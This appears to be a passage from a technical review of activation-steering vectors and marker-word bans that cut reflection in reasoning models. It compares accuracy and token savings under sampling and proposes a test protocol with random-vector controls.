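In the two most careful recent tests of reflection vectors, Vitenko and Hu et al. both sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. They mostly set generous token limits, with 32,768 tokens on MATH-500. Hu et al. used three seeds and found similar savings with each (22.5%, 22.3% and 20.7%), but left other decoding settings to future work. Very few published studies compare one reflection vector at several temperatures, and nobody seems to have repeated the stability-filtering result under sampling.

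In a near-replication of SEAL, Vitenko rebuilt the vector for Qwen3-1.7B and tested it on 400 mathematics questions with four samples each. At its default strength, the vector removed 66% of doubt paragraphs and reduced token use by 16.4%, while accuracy changed by −1.06 points, with an interval from −2.38 to +0.25. The vector therefore also reduced reflection in another model and under sampling, but it did not reproduce the 11-point accuracy gain that Chen and colleagues reported. The unsteered model already scored 91.4%, which left less room for a gain.

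An average score can also make a large loss on hard problems look small. Vitenko's own vector lowered the overall MATH-500 score by 3.05 points, but the score did not fall on the easiest of the five levels and fell by 8.2 points on the hardest. On competition problems, the vector lowered the score by 7.0 points.

### Banning marker words

A simpler way to reduce reflection is to lower the scores of marker words directly. Because the researcher chooses δ, the δ/T formula then holds exactly when comparing a penalised token with an unpenalised one. Chen and colleagues found that a penalty of 3 usually worked best. In a choice between a marker and one unpenalised token at T = 1, this penalty lowers the marker's probability from 0.70 to 0.10, or from 0.20 to 0.01. Banning the marker makes its probability zero at every temperature.

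Under greedy decoding, penalising both kinds of marker raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 67.0% to 76.6%, compared with 78.0% for SEAL. SEAL answered seven more questions correctly, so this test gives little reason to prefer the vector. Penalising only the reflection words gave 75.0%, although the average response shrank by just 2%. SEAL's advantage was clearer on programming problems with the 7-billion-parameter model, where it scored 51.7% compared with 46.3%.

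Vitenko compared bans with steering under sampling, on the same 400 questions.

| Method | Tokens saved | Doubt paragraphs removed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban at the start of paragraphs | 24.8% | 88.5% | −2.62 |
| Ban everywhere | 30.5% | 99.1% | −5.06 |
| Vitenko's vector, half strength | 29.8% | 83.0% | −1.62 |
| Vitenko's vector, full strength | 32.2% | 89.9% | −3.12 |

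Banning the words everywhere reduced accuracy the most, perhaps because "but" and "however" have many uses besides reflection. The half-strength vector saved more tokens than the ban at paragraph starts, and its accuracy was one point higher, though that difference could be due to chance.

The share of doubt paragraphs removed is a poor measure of success for a ban, because the detector looks for the same English words that the ban prevents. In one of Vitenko's examples, the model kept checking its answer in Chinese after the ban, and the detector found no doubt paragraphs. Steering can cause the same problem. On competition problems, 37% of responses switched into Chinese at full steering strength. A detector that works on ordinary traces therefore needs to be checked again on steered ones, ideally by people who can't tell which traces were steered.

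### A test protocol

The following procedure addresses these problems at a manageable cost.

1. Fix the vector, layer, strength, word list and analysis on development problems, then test on at least 400 new ones that cover a range of difficulty.
2. Use the same prompts in every condition. Include the unsteered model, the steered model, a short prompt asking for less reflection, and a penalty on marker words.
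3. Add at least three random vectors, one at a time, with the same length and at the same positions as the real one.
4. Generate four or more responses per problem at each of two temperatures, for instance 0.6 and 1.0. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) gives this as the range that providers usually suggest. Keep top-p the same at both, and add a greedy run only as a check for loops.
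5. Set a limit of about 32,000 tokens, and record which responses reach it and which loop.
6. At a fixed set of boundaries from unsteered traces, read the next-token probabilities with and without steering.
7. Report the behaviour rate, accuracy and truncation separately for each temperature, with paired intervals over problems.

Random-vector controls are needed because almost any disturbance can change how often a model reflects. On MATH-500, the effects of Vitenko's three random vectors ranged from a 5% increase in doubt paragraphs to a 33% decrease, and responses became 5% to 8% longer. Ward and colleagues found that random noise made "Wait" more common in another model. A drop of a quarter in reflection therefore doesn't show that a steering vector targets reflection. Reversing the vector is a useful extra check. When Zhuang and colleagues reversed the SEAL vector, accuracy at 1,024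 tokens fell from 0.182 to as low as 0.038. Random disturbance alone would not explain the effects in both directions, but reversal doesn't separate better reasoning from shorter responses. Running random-vector controls at several temperatures is practical, since *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) did so at five temperatures for a different task, generating software tests.

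A researcher who generates responses with a long token limit can also measure accuracy at shorter limits without generating new ones. The text before token 4,096 doesn't depend on whether the limit is 4,096 or 32,000, so the researcher can mark every response that was unfinished at 4,096 as wrong and recompute the accuracy. If steering helps at 4,096 tokens but not at 32,000, the benefit comes from finishing sooner.

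Step 6 measures the effect of steering before the texts diverge. Whole traces don't isolate this effect, because steering changes their length and therefore the number of boundaries. If the text is held fixed and a marker opens the reflection, the shift in log odds at each boundary estimates δ/T without sampling error. The same scores can be used to calculate the expected effect at any other temperature. If whole traces at the second temperature differ greatly from this prediction, the cause must be how the text develops after the boundary, such as new mistakes or loops.

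The three reported measures can change in different directions, and a single score would have hidden both results below. Hu and colleagues found that their strongest setting on MATH-500 saved fewer tokens than a milder one (26.5% compared with 29.6%), possibly because 1.1% of responses now fell into loops. Accuracy dropped by another 1.1 points. In an earlier test by Vitenko, two vectors each removed about 90% of doubt paragraphs, but one shortened the median reasoning by 55% and the other by 27%.

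The test needs 16,000 responses if it uses 400 problems, with four responses per problem at each of two temperatures and under each of five conditions (the unsteered model, the steered model and three random vectors). At 5,000 tokens per response, that is about 80 million tokens. Including the prompt and the penalty as two more conditions adds another 32 million. In Vitenko's tests of this size, the intervals for a change in accuracy extended about 1.5 points either side of the estimate. That is precise enough to detect a five-point gain, but showing that steering lowers accuracy by less than one point would take more problems.
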